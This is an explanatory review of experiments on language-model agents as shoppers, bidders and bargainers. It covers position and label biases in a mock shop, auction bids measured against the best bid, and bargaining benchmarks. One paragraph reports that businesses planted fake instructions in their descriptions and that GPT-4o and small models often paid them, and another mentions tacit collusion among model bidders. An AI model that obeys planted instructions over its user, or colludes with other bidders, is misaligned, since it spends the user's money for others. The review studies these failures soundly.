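In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues describe ACES, a simulator that pairs a language-model agent with a mock shop. The shop stocks eight kinds of goods, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight Amazon products of each kind. The agent receives a screenshot of the eight products of one kind, arranged in two rows of four, and an instruction to pick a good one for a typical person who has stated no particular requirements. It explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The main experiments ran in August and September 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers did not use extended reasoning because it slows agents down.

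Before each purchase, a program shuffles the products' positions, multiplies each price by a random factor that usually changes it by less than about a third, and changes the ratings and review counts. It also randomly labels one to four products "Sponsored", one "Overall Pick" and another as low in stock. A real shop may put better products in the top row, but here position is random, so if a stapler sells better in the top row than in the bottom row, the row is the cause.

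The researchers then fit a discrete-choice model, the conditional logit, to about 3,800 purchases per model. It gives each product j on the page a score:

Vⱼ = position weight + label weights + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ (rating) + β₃ ln(number of reviews) + a constant for the product

The softmax formula, with T = 1, turns these scores into the probability of buying each product. Here the researchers cannot read the scores, so they estimate the weights that best explain the purchases. A feature with weight β multiplies a product's odds by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label has a weight of 1.060, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. If the agent would buy a product 10% of the time without the label, it would buy it 24% of the time with the label.

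### Tasks with a clearly best product

No purchase in the main experiment is right or wrong, because the typical person's tastes are unknown. The researchers therefore also ran simpler tests, in which the eight listings were identical except for their price or their rating. An agent that bought at random would miss the best listing 87.5% of the time. The models missed it this often:

| | One listing 1% cheaper | One listing 10% cheaper | Prices differ by about 30 cents | One rating higher by 0.1 |
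|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 8.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 17.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, although Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked the higher rating four times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agents' explanations suggest that the failures have several causes. Sometimes the agent described all eight products as identical, which means it misread the screenshot, so its choice isn't evidence of its preferences. Sometimes it noticed the cheaper listing but dismissed the price as a display error, or bought at the "standard" price instead. A cautious person might also distrust an odd price, but would be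 unlikely to distrust one that is only 1% lower.

### The price of a position

Weights on different features are easier to compare when converted into equivalent price changes. Suppose a product moves from the bottom row to the top row and its seller multiplies the price by λ. The score stays the same if β₁ ln λ + β(row) = 0, which gives λ = exp(−β(row)/β₁). For Claude Sonnet 4, the row weight is 1.224 and the price weight is −1.623, so λ is about 2.13. The seller could charge 113% more in the top row than in the bottom row without losing sales.

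Seen from the bottom row, the same product would have to be 53% cheaper to sell equally well. A $20 stapler in the top row competes on equal terms with an identical one at $9.41 just below it. The offsetting price cut is 48% for GPT-4.1 and 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same calculation gives the price change that each of the other features is worth:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
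|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |

All three models favour cheap, well-rated and widely reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would. They also favour certain positions on the page, although position carried no information about quality in this shop. Many real shops put popular products first, so trusting the ranking might be a reasonable habit, but the bias mostly persisted when the agents were explicitly told not to be influenced by position. Claude Sonnet 4's row weight fell only from 1.25 to 1.04. The agents still favoured certain positions when they received the products as a plain text list, so the bias isn't a problem of reading screenshots. With the text list,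 Claude Sonnet 4's odds of buying a product were 7.5 times higher when the product was listed first than when it was listed last.

Telling the model that the user was price sensitive helped much more. Claude Sonnet 4's price weight strengthened from −1.74 to −5.64 and its row weight halved. Together these changes cut the value of the top row from 105% of the price to 11%. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 97% to 7%. Users who care about price can therefore reduce the effect of row position by telling their shopping agent so.

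*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) likewise finds that the value of a position depends on how much the agent cares about price. At equal prices, every model chose the first slot almost every time. The price difference needed to offset this preference was at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which largely ignored prices. How often an agent picks the first option is therefore a poor guide to how much the bias costs its user.

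Later experiments suggest that position bias has become more manageable but has not disappeared. Besbes and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview with ACES and still found position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored products and a large benefit from the platform's endorsement. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that position affects the final choice mainly when a model uses little reasoning effort. More effort also reduced the disadvantage of listings in the middle for every model that showed this disadvantage. ACES's main experiments excluded extended reasoning, so their figures may well overstate the bias of agents that use it.

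### How far the weights can be trusted

The estimated weights describe an agent's behaviour on pages like those in the experiment, but they can predict its behaviour very poorly on other pages. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's price weight implies that a 10% discount on one of eight identical products would raise that product's share of purchases from 12.5% to about 14.5%. In the simple test with that discount, Claude Sonnet 4 bought the cheaper product every time.

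The likely reason is that the agents do not trade features off at a fixed rate. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which agents chose between products with random prices, ratings and nudges. Price mattered less when the ratings differed. When the ratings matched, price was almost decisive, and it shifted Llama 4 Maverick's choices towards the cheaper product by 93.2 percentage points. Such an agent seems to compare ratings before it looks at prices. This rule can be consistent, but a statistical model with one fixed weight per feature describes it poorly. The conditional logit also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which most of the language models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment violated.

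The 53% price cut is therefore an average over the pages the agent saw. It is good evidence that position strongly affects what Claude Sonnet 4 chooses with that prompt, but a seller shouldn't use it to set a price.

### Concentrated demand, model updates and rewritten descriptions

To measure market shares, the ACES researchers shuffled only the products' positions, 1,000 times for each kind of product. Each agent tended to buy a few favourite products and ignored some of the others entirely. The favourites differed between models.

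The agents' choices also changed when a provider updated its model. During the project, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best-selling brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed, and the shares of a Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each fell by about 25 percentage points. The preview version had slightly disfavoured products in the top row, but its successor clearly favoured them. The weight Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to the top row then almost doubled between August and September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same. The shoppers' needs, the products and the prices had not changed, so sellers could not have predicted these shifts from market conditions.

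Sellers can respond by rewriting their descriptions for the agents. In one experiment, the researchers picked a product at random, gave GPT-4.1 its features, a screenshot of the page and the sales of all eight products, and asked it to suggest a more appealing description without inventing anything. They then repeated the same 200 shuffled purchases with the new text. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

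In three quarters of the combinations of product and buyer, the rewrite did not significantly change the product's share, but some of the remaining gains were very large. One desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its title changed from "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and a string of features to "Large PU Leather Desk Pad" and a shorter string. The old title already contained the material and the exact dimensions. If the agent had a stable preference over desk pads, rewording the same facts should not have mattered so much. The same rewrite gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the latter gain was not significant.

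### A marketplace with agents on both sides

ACES assigns the customer no preferences, so it cannot be used to judge whether an agent bought the right product. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a simulated market that Microsoft released in October 2025. Every customer and every business has its own language-model agent. The customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. The businesses are fictional Mexican restaurants or building contractors, with up to 300 businesses for 100 customers.

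Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The order satisfies the customer only if it includes everything. If Vᵢ is what customer i gains from a satisfactory order, Pⱼ is the price of transaction j, and Fᵢⱼ is 1 for a satisfactory order and 0 otherwise, then the customer's utility is

Uᵢⱼ = Vᵢ × Fᵢⱼ − Pⱼ

The experimenters set Vᵢ at twice the average price of the items. Suppose the items cost $20 on average, so the right order is worth $40. A customer who pays $18 for it gains $22, but one who pays $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating loses $18. Welfare is the sum of these amounts over all completed transactions. It excludes what the sellers earn, which allocative efficiency includes.

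This design allows a comparison with the best possible outcome, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all the requirements. When a perfect search tool gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this optimum. They did better than a random choice among all businesses that met the requirements, so they must have used prices as well. Welfare was lower with an ordinary keyword search, where the agents wrote their own queries and read pages of ten results. But the proprietary models still beat a rule that ignores the extras and always buys from the cheapest business with the right items.

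When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it can probably do better than its figure indicates. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but gained nothing by it. An agent that could ignore the additional results would never lose by receiving them, so the decline is a failure to serve the customer's goal.

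The businesses could also try to mislead the agents through their descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid businesses whose descriptions contained fake instructions, and sometimes paid only those businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every tactic, including invented awards and customer reviews.

### Whether taking the first proposal is irrational

The most striking result is that all the models favoured the first proposal to arrive, which won between 60% and 100% of purchases, while the third won almost none. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold, but GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. Those percentages match 9 and 2 purchases out of 15. If the samples were that small, the exact ratios are unreliable, although every model favoured the first proposal.

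Position in the search results, by contrast, hardly mattered for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This seems to conflict with ACES, but agents in ACES bought straight from the page, whereas here they first had to talk to the businesses. The order of the replies may have influenced their choices instead of the order on the page.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. Economists call this satisficing, and it can be rational when looking further is costly. Suppose an agent holds an acceptable offer at price p, and another acceptable offer is equally likely to be at any price from $16 to $24. Waiting to see that offer saves an average of (p − 16)²/16 dollars. The agent should wait only if waiting costs less than this saving, which is $1 when p is $20 and about six cents when p is $17.

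Magentic Marketplace does not penalise waiting, since its utility formula has no term for time or messages. The agent's instructions are to find the lowest price among businesses that meet every requirement. By the experiment's standard, accepting the first proposal is therefore a mistake whenever a cheaper suitable one would have followed. In actual use, long conversations take up computing resources and the user's time, so stopping early might serve an agent well.

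The test of proposal order cannot show how much customers lose when an agent habitually accepts the first proposal. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses to test the effect of position in the search results. If the proposals in the order test were also identical, accepting the first one lost the customer nothing. A better test would vary the spread of prices and tell the agent the cost of each further message. An agent that was saving search costs would accept the first proposal less often as the spread grew or the cost fell, while a biased agent would accept it just as often.

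The experiment with more search results gives some indirect evidence that the agents were not just satisficing. A customer who pays the average price for the right order gains an amount equal to that price, so losing 65% of this gain through overpaying alone would mean paying about 65% more than average. More likely, Claude Sonnet 4 often bought an order that didn't meet the requirements or failed to complete a purchase, and neither counts as taking the first *acceptable* offer. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list makes agents talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first.

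### Whether agents' demand is more uniform than people's

If most shoppers used the same few models, any shared habit would affect a large part of the market at once. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) collects early evidence that demand from agents may be more uniform than from people. That evidence includes the concentrated purchases in ACES and Chen and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5's choices varied less than those of their human subjects.

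The ACES result is weaker evidence than it looks, because ACES gave one model the same instruction 1,000 times, to shop for a typical person. The purchases therefore show what an agent does for one imaginary customer, rather than for 1,000 real customers who would ask for different things. ACES also had no human comparison group. On its mixed pages, the agents' average price sensitivity was close to earlier estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands.

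*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* tested people as well as agents. According to the MIT Media Lab, its experiments covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. People's choices shifted by 4 percentage points in response to the order of the products, 5 to a better rating, 9.4 to a lower price and 9.9 to a nudge. Some shifts among the agents exceeded 90 points. A small price advantage that changes the choice of one person in ten could therefore determine nearly every purchase that a particular model makes. This is strong evidence that agents react more uniformly than people to the same page, but not that they choose worse, since most users would want the cheaper of two equally rated products.

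Giving agents different instructions could restore some of the variety. Reusens and colleagues point to experiments in which models given different occupations and incomes behaved like different households, but note that models follow uncommon preferences unreliably. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents agreed on real exchanges of goods, each following instructions based on an interview with its owner. Such instructions give the agents different goals, but the agents still share a model. If an update makes that model more likely to choose products in the top row or from a particular brand, it can shift all their purchases in the same direction on the same day.

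## Auction experiments with a known best bid

In an auction where each bidder has an assigned value for the prize, economists can calculate the best bid to the dollar under several sets of rules. Researchers can then measure how far above or below the best bid an agent's bid was. Shopping experiments seldom have a right answer to compare with an agent's choice.

This line of work began with AucArena, a simulated auction that Jiangjie Chen and colleagues described in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (2023). Language models with limited budgets bid against each other for a series of items. The best bid depended on the rivals' budgets and plans, so it was hard to tell which bids were mistakes. Later experiments use simpler auctions that economists have run with people for decades. These auctions have a single seller, unlike double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both name prices.

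### How to calculate the best bid

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the prize at 60 and the highest rival bid is r. If r is below 60, a bid of 60 wins and earns 60 − r, and any other winning bid would earn the same because the price would still be r. If r is above 60, a bid of 60 loses, but winning would mean paying more than the prize is worth. Bidding 60 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the rivals do, and this holds for any attitude to risk.

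In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A bidder who values the item at 60 earns nothing by bidding 60, and a lower bid earns more if it wins but wins less often. Suppose there are n bidders with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, and each of the n − 1 rivals bids a fixed fraction a of its value. A bid of b beats them all with probability (b/(100a))ⁿ⁻¹, so a bidder with value v has an expected profit proportional to (v − b)bⁿ⁻¹. The bid that maximizes this is b = (n − 1)v/n, and it is an equilibrium for everyone to bid this way. For example, a bidder with value 60 and two rivals bids 40.

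This result assumes that bidders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. A risk-averse bidder accepts a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. For example, if it scores a profit of x as √x, the same calculation with two rivals gives a bid of 80% of its value, or 48.

Both examples have private values, meaning each bidder knows what the prize is worth to it. In a common-value auction, such as one for drilling rights, the prize is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only an estimate. Suppose four bidders' estimates have random errors spread uniformly from −10 to 10. On average, the four errors divide that range into five equal gaps of 4, so the highest estimate is 6 too high. If everyone bids their estimate in a first-price auction, the winner overpays by 6 on average, an effect called the winner's curse. With seven bidders, the average overpayment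 is 7.5.

A rational bidder lowers its bid to correct for this. In the first-price equilibrium of the example, each bidder bids 10 below its estimate, as long as the estimate isn't near the limits of what the prize could be worth. The first 6 cancels the expected error, and the other 4 is profit. In the second-price equilibrium, each bidder bids only 5 below its estimate, because the winner pays a rival's lower bid.

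### Sealed bids and rising clocks

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models for less than $400. In the standard version, three bidders play 15 rounds, with new values between $0 and $99 each round. Each agent is instructed to maximise long-run profit. It writes a plan, learns its value and bids. It then sees all the bids and its own profit, and writes a reflection that it can read in later rounds.

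The agents generally bid more when their values were higher, as people do. In the second-price auction, 22% of their bids equalled the bidder's value, 66% were below it and 12% were above it. In a 1993 experiment by the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin, people bid their value 27% of the time and above it 67% of the time. The agents were therefore wrong about as often as people, but mostly because they bid too low rather than too high.

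Shah and colleagues also tested a third-price auction, in which the equilibrium bid with three bidders is twice the bidder's value. Their instructions capped bids at $99, so an agent with a value above $49.50 couldn't make that bid. The low bids they observed are therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

An ascending clock auction has the same best strategy as a second-price auction but is easier to play. The price rises in steps, and each bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. An agent with a value of 60 that sees a price of 45 can tell that it has nothing to lose by staying for now, without having to imagine what the others might do. The economist Shengwu Li calls such a rule obviously strategy-proof, meaning that whenever the bidder could depart from the best strategy, the worst result of following it is at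 least as good as the best result of departing.

The clock format brought the models' bids closer to their values by about as much as it had for people. With values between $0 and $40, the average gap between bid and value was $6.26 in the sealed auction and $1.83 in the clock auctions. Li's human subjects had gaps of $6.52 and $2.48. Hiding when rivals left made no significant difference to the models, so they were not simply learning from their rivals' exits. The clock figures exclude winners, because the auction ends before a winner reveals when it would have left.

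*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found the same improvement in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. When the models' values ranged from $0 to $49, all four bid too little on average in the sealed auction, and each bid closer to its value in the clock auction. Gemma improved most, from $5.30 too low to $0.30 too low.

### The same order of difficulty without the same bids

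The claims about human likeness have narrowed with each version of this research. A 2024 workshop paper, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory*, reported that the agents showed many of the same behavioural traits as human participants. The 2025 version described the results as consistent with risk-averse human bidders, even though it reported that the agents' errors in the second-price auction were the opposite of those humans make. The September 2026 version, retitled *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, covers five models.

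A model preserves an ordering in this sense if it does worse in the auction formats where people do worse. Its errors can still be much larger or smaller than people's, or in the other direction. A researcher could use such a model to predict which of two auction designs will confuse people more, but not what people will bid or how much revenue the seller will earn.

Shah and colleagues measure difficulty by the average distance between actual bids and the best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. The table lists five private-value formats from hardest to easiest for people. "Correlated values" means a bidder with a high value can expect its rivals to have high values too.

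| Format, hardest for people first | GPT-4o's average deviation |
|---|---|
| First-price | 27.6% |
| Second-price, correlated values | 10.7% |
| Clock, rivals' exits hidden | 0.5% |
| Second-price, independent values | 8.7% |
| Clock, rivals' exits announced | 0.8% |

GPT-4o's results put eight of the ten pairs of auction formats in the same order as human results. This is modest evidence by itself, since a random ordering of the five formats would match at least that many pairs about 12% of the time. The human ranking is also approximate, because Shah and colleagues reconstructed it from averages in published experiments. The evidence for a gap between first-price and second-price auctions is stronger, and the gap persisted when they changed GPT-4o's temperature.

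The errors resemble human errors much less in their direction. For auctions with independent values, the next table shows how bids more than 2% away from the best bid split between too low and too high.

| | First-price: too low / too high | Second-price: too low / too high | Second-price bids within 2% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32 / 68 | 8 / 92 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 14 / 86 | 81 / 19 | 31% |
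| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 / 98 | 33 / 67 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 / 90 | 100 / 0 | 74% |
| GPT-5-mini | no errors | 100 / 0 | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 / 18 | 94 / 6 | 4% |

GPT-4o's figures are based on 270 to 285 bids per format, and the other models' figures on 87 to 90. GPT-5-mini's "100 / 0" represents a single bid.

An agent could produce much of this pattern by bidding the same fraction of its value in every auction. If it always bid 85%, it would be 27.5% above the equilibrium in a three-bidder first-price auction and 15% below the best bid in a second-price auction. It would seem to find first-price auctions harder, as people do, even though it ignored the rules. GPT-4o did better than this in second-price auctions, so it must have adjusted to the rules to some extent. The habit also can't explain why GPT-4o left the clock auctions so close to its value. The effect of the clock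 is therefore better evidence that GPT-4o shares people's difficulties than the gap between the two sealed auctions is.

The human ordering appeared only in models of middling ability. Llama-3-8B deviated by more than 38% in every private-value format and reversed the human order. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, deviated by less than 1.4% in the sealed private-value auctions, so its errors were too small to rank meaningfully. In the clock auctions it gave the best strategy immediately and never completed the step-by-step procedure. GPT-5-mini would be the better choice to bid for a client, but it makes too few mistakes to be much use for predicting human ones.

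### Common values and mixed company

Shah and colleagues also had GPT-4o play common-value auctions with four to seven bidders. In equilibrium, winners make a profit on average. GPT-4o's winners lost money in every first-price setting, and their losses grew with the number of rivals:

| Bidders | First-price: average profit | First-price: winners with a profit | Second-price: average profit | Second-price: winners with a profit |
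|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

People show a similar pattern. In a 1986 experiment by Kagel and Levin, winners lost about $1.68 on average with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. All five models in the 2026 version deviated more in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people do.

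Second-price rules reduce overpayment even when bidders don't correct for the winner's curse, so GPT-4o's better results under those rules don't show that it understood the curse better. In the earlier example with four bidders, if everyone bids their uncorrected estimate, the winner overpays by an average of 6 under first-price rules. Under second-price rules, the winner pays the second-highest estimate, which is on average only 2 too high.

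In all these auctions, models bid against copies of themselves. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, instead put ChatGPT and DeepSeek into common-value auctions against programs that stood in for human bidders, some of which followed the equilibrium strategy. Both language models bid somewhat below their estimates, but when their estimates were high they bid too aggressively and suffered the winner's curse. When their estimates were low, they barely allowed for the chance that the estimate was too low. Feedback from earlier rounds reduced the winner's curse. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that GPT-4o improved over 15 rounds, but they checked this only in private-value auctions.

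The study's main conclusion is that the equilibrium strategy may not be the best reply when rivals are language models, particularly aggressive ones. This cannot happen in a second-price auction with private values, where bidding one's value is best whatever the rivals do. In other auctions, the equilibrium bid is guaranteed to be best only if the rivals also play the equilibrium.

The size of the loss depends on the auction rules and on how the rivals err. In the four-bidder example with second-price rules, if the three rivals bid their uncorrected estimates, the best reply is to bid about 6.7 below one's estimate instead of the equilibrium 5. The equilibrium bid still earns about 80% of the best possible profit. With first-price rules and the same rivals, the equilibrium bid of 10 below one's estimate remains best. Aggressive rivals therefore don't always change the best bid, and a bidder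 needs to know what kind of mistakes they make. Repeated auctions also allow collusion, which *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports among small groups of language-model bidders.

### Prompts that improve the bids

The 2025 version tested six additions to the instructions for the second-price auction. It measured how well bids matched the bidders' values using R², which is 1 if every bid equals the value and can be negative if the match is very poor. The score was 0.48 without an addition, 0.84 when the prompt walked the agent through what would happen if it bid a little more or less, and 0.95 when the prompt revealed the best strategy. When the prompt falsely recommended bidding half the value, the score fell to −0.83. Some of these agents raised their bids in later rounds, but they didn't recover fully.

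Describing the sealed auction as if it were a clock auction gave different results in the 2025 and 2026 versions of the study. In the 2025 version, this description nearly eliminated bids above value but lowered the score to 0.30. In the 2026 version, it reduced errors in three of four model families, and Gemma 3 27B's average deviation fell from 26.3% to 13.5%. Shah and colleagues disclose that they told agents in an earlier GPT-4o run to bid no more than their own value. That instruction would prevent overbidding by itself, so the newer results are better evidence of the description's effect.

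Zhu and colleagues compared prompts that explain the rules with prompts that ask for more thinking. Without any added text, their four models missed the best bid by an average of $3.20. A reminder that the bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays, reduced the error to $1.95. Also setting out both possible outcomes reduced it to $1.29. Asking the agents to consider the worst case for each bid raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43%, but hardly changed the bids. Asking them to think about their opponents' likely bids increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93.

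The two improvements were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly missed the usual threshold once Zhu and colleagues corrected for all 20 prompts they had tried. They also chose models that made enough mistakes to leave room for improvement, and these prompts can do little to improve a stronger model that already bids its value.

### Why a model bids wrongly

In the first-price auctions that Shah and colleagues reported in 2025, about 18% of bids were at or above the bidder's value. They suggested that risk aversion might explain the high bids, as economists often argue for people, but it can't explain these, because a bid at value earns nothing and a higher one can only lose money.

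Risk aversion explains the second-price bids even less, because a cautious bidder also does best by bidding their own value. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents a risk-averse persona, their average error in this auction rose from $3.20 to $4.71. The agents seem to have associated caution with low bids without checking whether a low bid reduced any risk. In the 2025 experiments, telling agents to be risk neutral did not eliminate the underbidding.

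The agents' written plans suggest that they often misunderstand what the rules imply. The most common plan in Zhu and colleagues' second-price auctions was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. Bidding below value makes sense in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction a lower bid doesn't reduce the price the winner pays. A habit of bidding just below value would make bids too high in first-price auctions and too low in second-price ones. Agents also bid better when told that their bid doesn't set the price, which is consistent with a misunderstanding of the rules.

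Plans are an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it, so the mistake was usually already in the plan. But the prompts that improved the bids did not make the agents explain the rules correctly more often. A firm testing a prompt should therefore check the bids as well as the explanations.

A third possibility is that the models imitate human data. If they copied how people bid in second-price auction experiments, they should mostly bid too much, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to err by bidding too much, as people do. The models could still be imitating what people write about auctions, such as advice never to bid one's full value, but these experiments don't test that.

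Imitation is harder to rule out in the eBay-style auctions that Shah and colleagues simulated. When the closing time was fixed, the eventual winner usually made its decisive bid in the last period, a tactic called sniping that is common on eBay. When a late bid could extend the auction, the decisive bid came much earlier, as it did in Amazon's early auctions, which had such a rule. The agents may have responded sensibly to the closing rule, but they may also have drawn on what people write about eBay, because the instructions said that this was an eBay auction. Repeating the experiment without the name would help separate these explanations.

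A model can also calculate the best bid correctly and then choose another. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave six small open reasoning models a value and five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The prompt stated the formula for expected profit, so the models didn't have to predict their rivals' bids or work out the rules. In auctions based on eBay prices, when the researchers stopped the reasoning after 768 tokens, wrong answers cost 7% to 17% of the profit that a calculator's bids would have earned.

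Arithmetic mistakes explained little of this loss for five of the six models. Sometimes the limit cut off the reasoning before the model had worked through every option. In other cases the model finished its list and ranked the best option first, but still answered with another bid. The wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu, wherever it was listed. An observer who saw only the bids could easily mistake this for risk aversion. When Khaleti and colleagues let five of the models reason for up to 4,096 tokens, the models recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over answering without reasoning. Much of the loss therefore came from the researchers' limit.

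## Bargaining experiments with a known solution

An auction's rules determine the price from the bids, but a single buyer and seller who bargain have to agree on a price themselves, and neither gains anything if they fail. This makes an agent's bargaining harder to judge than its bidding, and the result depends on which benchmark is used.

### The price range and the alternating-offers solution

The simplest benchmark is the range between the two reservation prices. If a seller will accept no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000, any price in between benefits both. If they agree on a price outside the range, one of them has made a mistake, and if they fail to agree, they forgo a joint gain of $10,000. The range does not determine how they should divide that gain.

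The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that the loss from waiting can determine how two sides split a gain. Suppose they take turns proposing how to split a gain of 1, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a side's share by d. Let x be the share that a proposer can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore offers exactly dx and keeps 1 − dx. Solving x = 1 − dx gives x = 1/(1 + d). At d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526, the responder gets 0.474, and they agree immediately.

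When the two sides have different discount factors, p for the proposer and r for the responder, by the same reasoning the proposer's share is (1 − r)/(1 − pr). An impatient side with a factor of 0.4 facing a patient one with 0.9 gets 15.6% if it makes the first offer and 6.2% if the other side does.

These formulas assume that bargaining can go on forever. With a limit of ten rounds, the side that didn't open makes the last offer, and if both factors are 0.9, the opener's share falls to 34%. The limit has little effect when one side is very impatient. With factors of 0.4 and 0.9, it changes the opener's share by less than one percentage point.

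### Why some delay is rational

In Rubinstein's solution, the two sides agree immediately because each can calculate what the other will accept. With private information, they can no longer be certain of this. Suppose a seller with no costs knows only that a buyer values an item at either $10 or $4, with equal probability, and that d is 0.9. The seller plans to ask $4.60 first and $4 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at $10 gains $5.40 by accepting the first offer. Waiting for the second is worth 0.9 × $6, also $5.40, so the buyer loses nothing by accepting now. A buyer who values the item at $4 has to wait for the second offer.

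The seller earns an average of 0.5 × $4.60 + 0.5 × 0.9 × $4 = $4.10, more than the $4 it would get by asking $4 immediately. Half the sales happen a round late, but the delay helps the seller find out what the buyer is willing to pay. To judge whether agents delay too much, an experimenter therefore needs to know how long rational bargainers would take with the same private information.

### A supply contract with hidden demand

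Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, made this comparison using a game that Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu analysed in 2015. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. Only the buyer knows which average applies, and the seller considers both equally likely.

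Each unit costs half its retail price to make, so it is worth making if it has at least an even chance of selling. Joint profit is therefore highest when the order equals average demand, at about $2,160 with high demand and $960 with low demand.

The main experiment varies demand (high or low), who makes the first offer (buyer or seller), and the buyer/seller discount factors (0.9/0.9, 0.7/0.9, 0.4/0.9 or 0.9/0.4), which gives 16 conditions. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with itself 15 times in each condition, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. Another 7,680 negotiations paired different models or used a different prompt. All nine models are less capable than the leading models of October 2026.

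The prompts gave the agents the profit formulas, both discount factors and the odds of each level of demand. They told the agents to maximise their discounted profit but did not explain how to play. Agents could send messages along with their offers, and both earned nothing if they had no deal after ten rounds.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy and updates its beliefs from the other's offers. When the buyer opens, its offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer in the second round. Bargaining lasts an average of 1.25 rounds over all conditions, and the delay reduces joint profit by less than 4%. Feng and his co-authors had solved only the version in which the seller opens, so Liang and Xu derived the solution for the version in which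 the buyer opens.

| | Rounds | Share of best joint profit, ignoring delay | Share after discounting | Deals at a loss to one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

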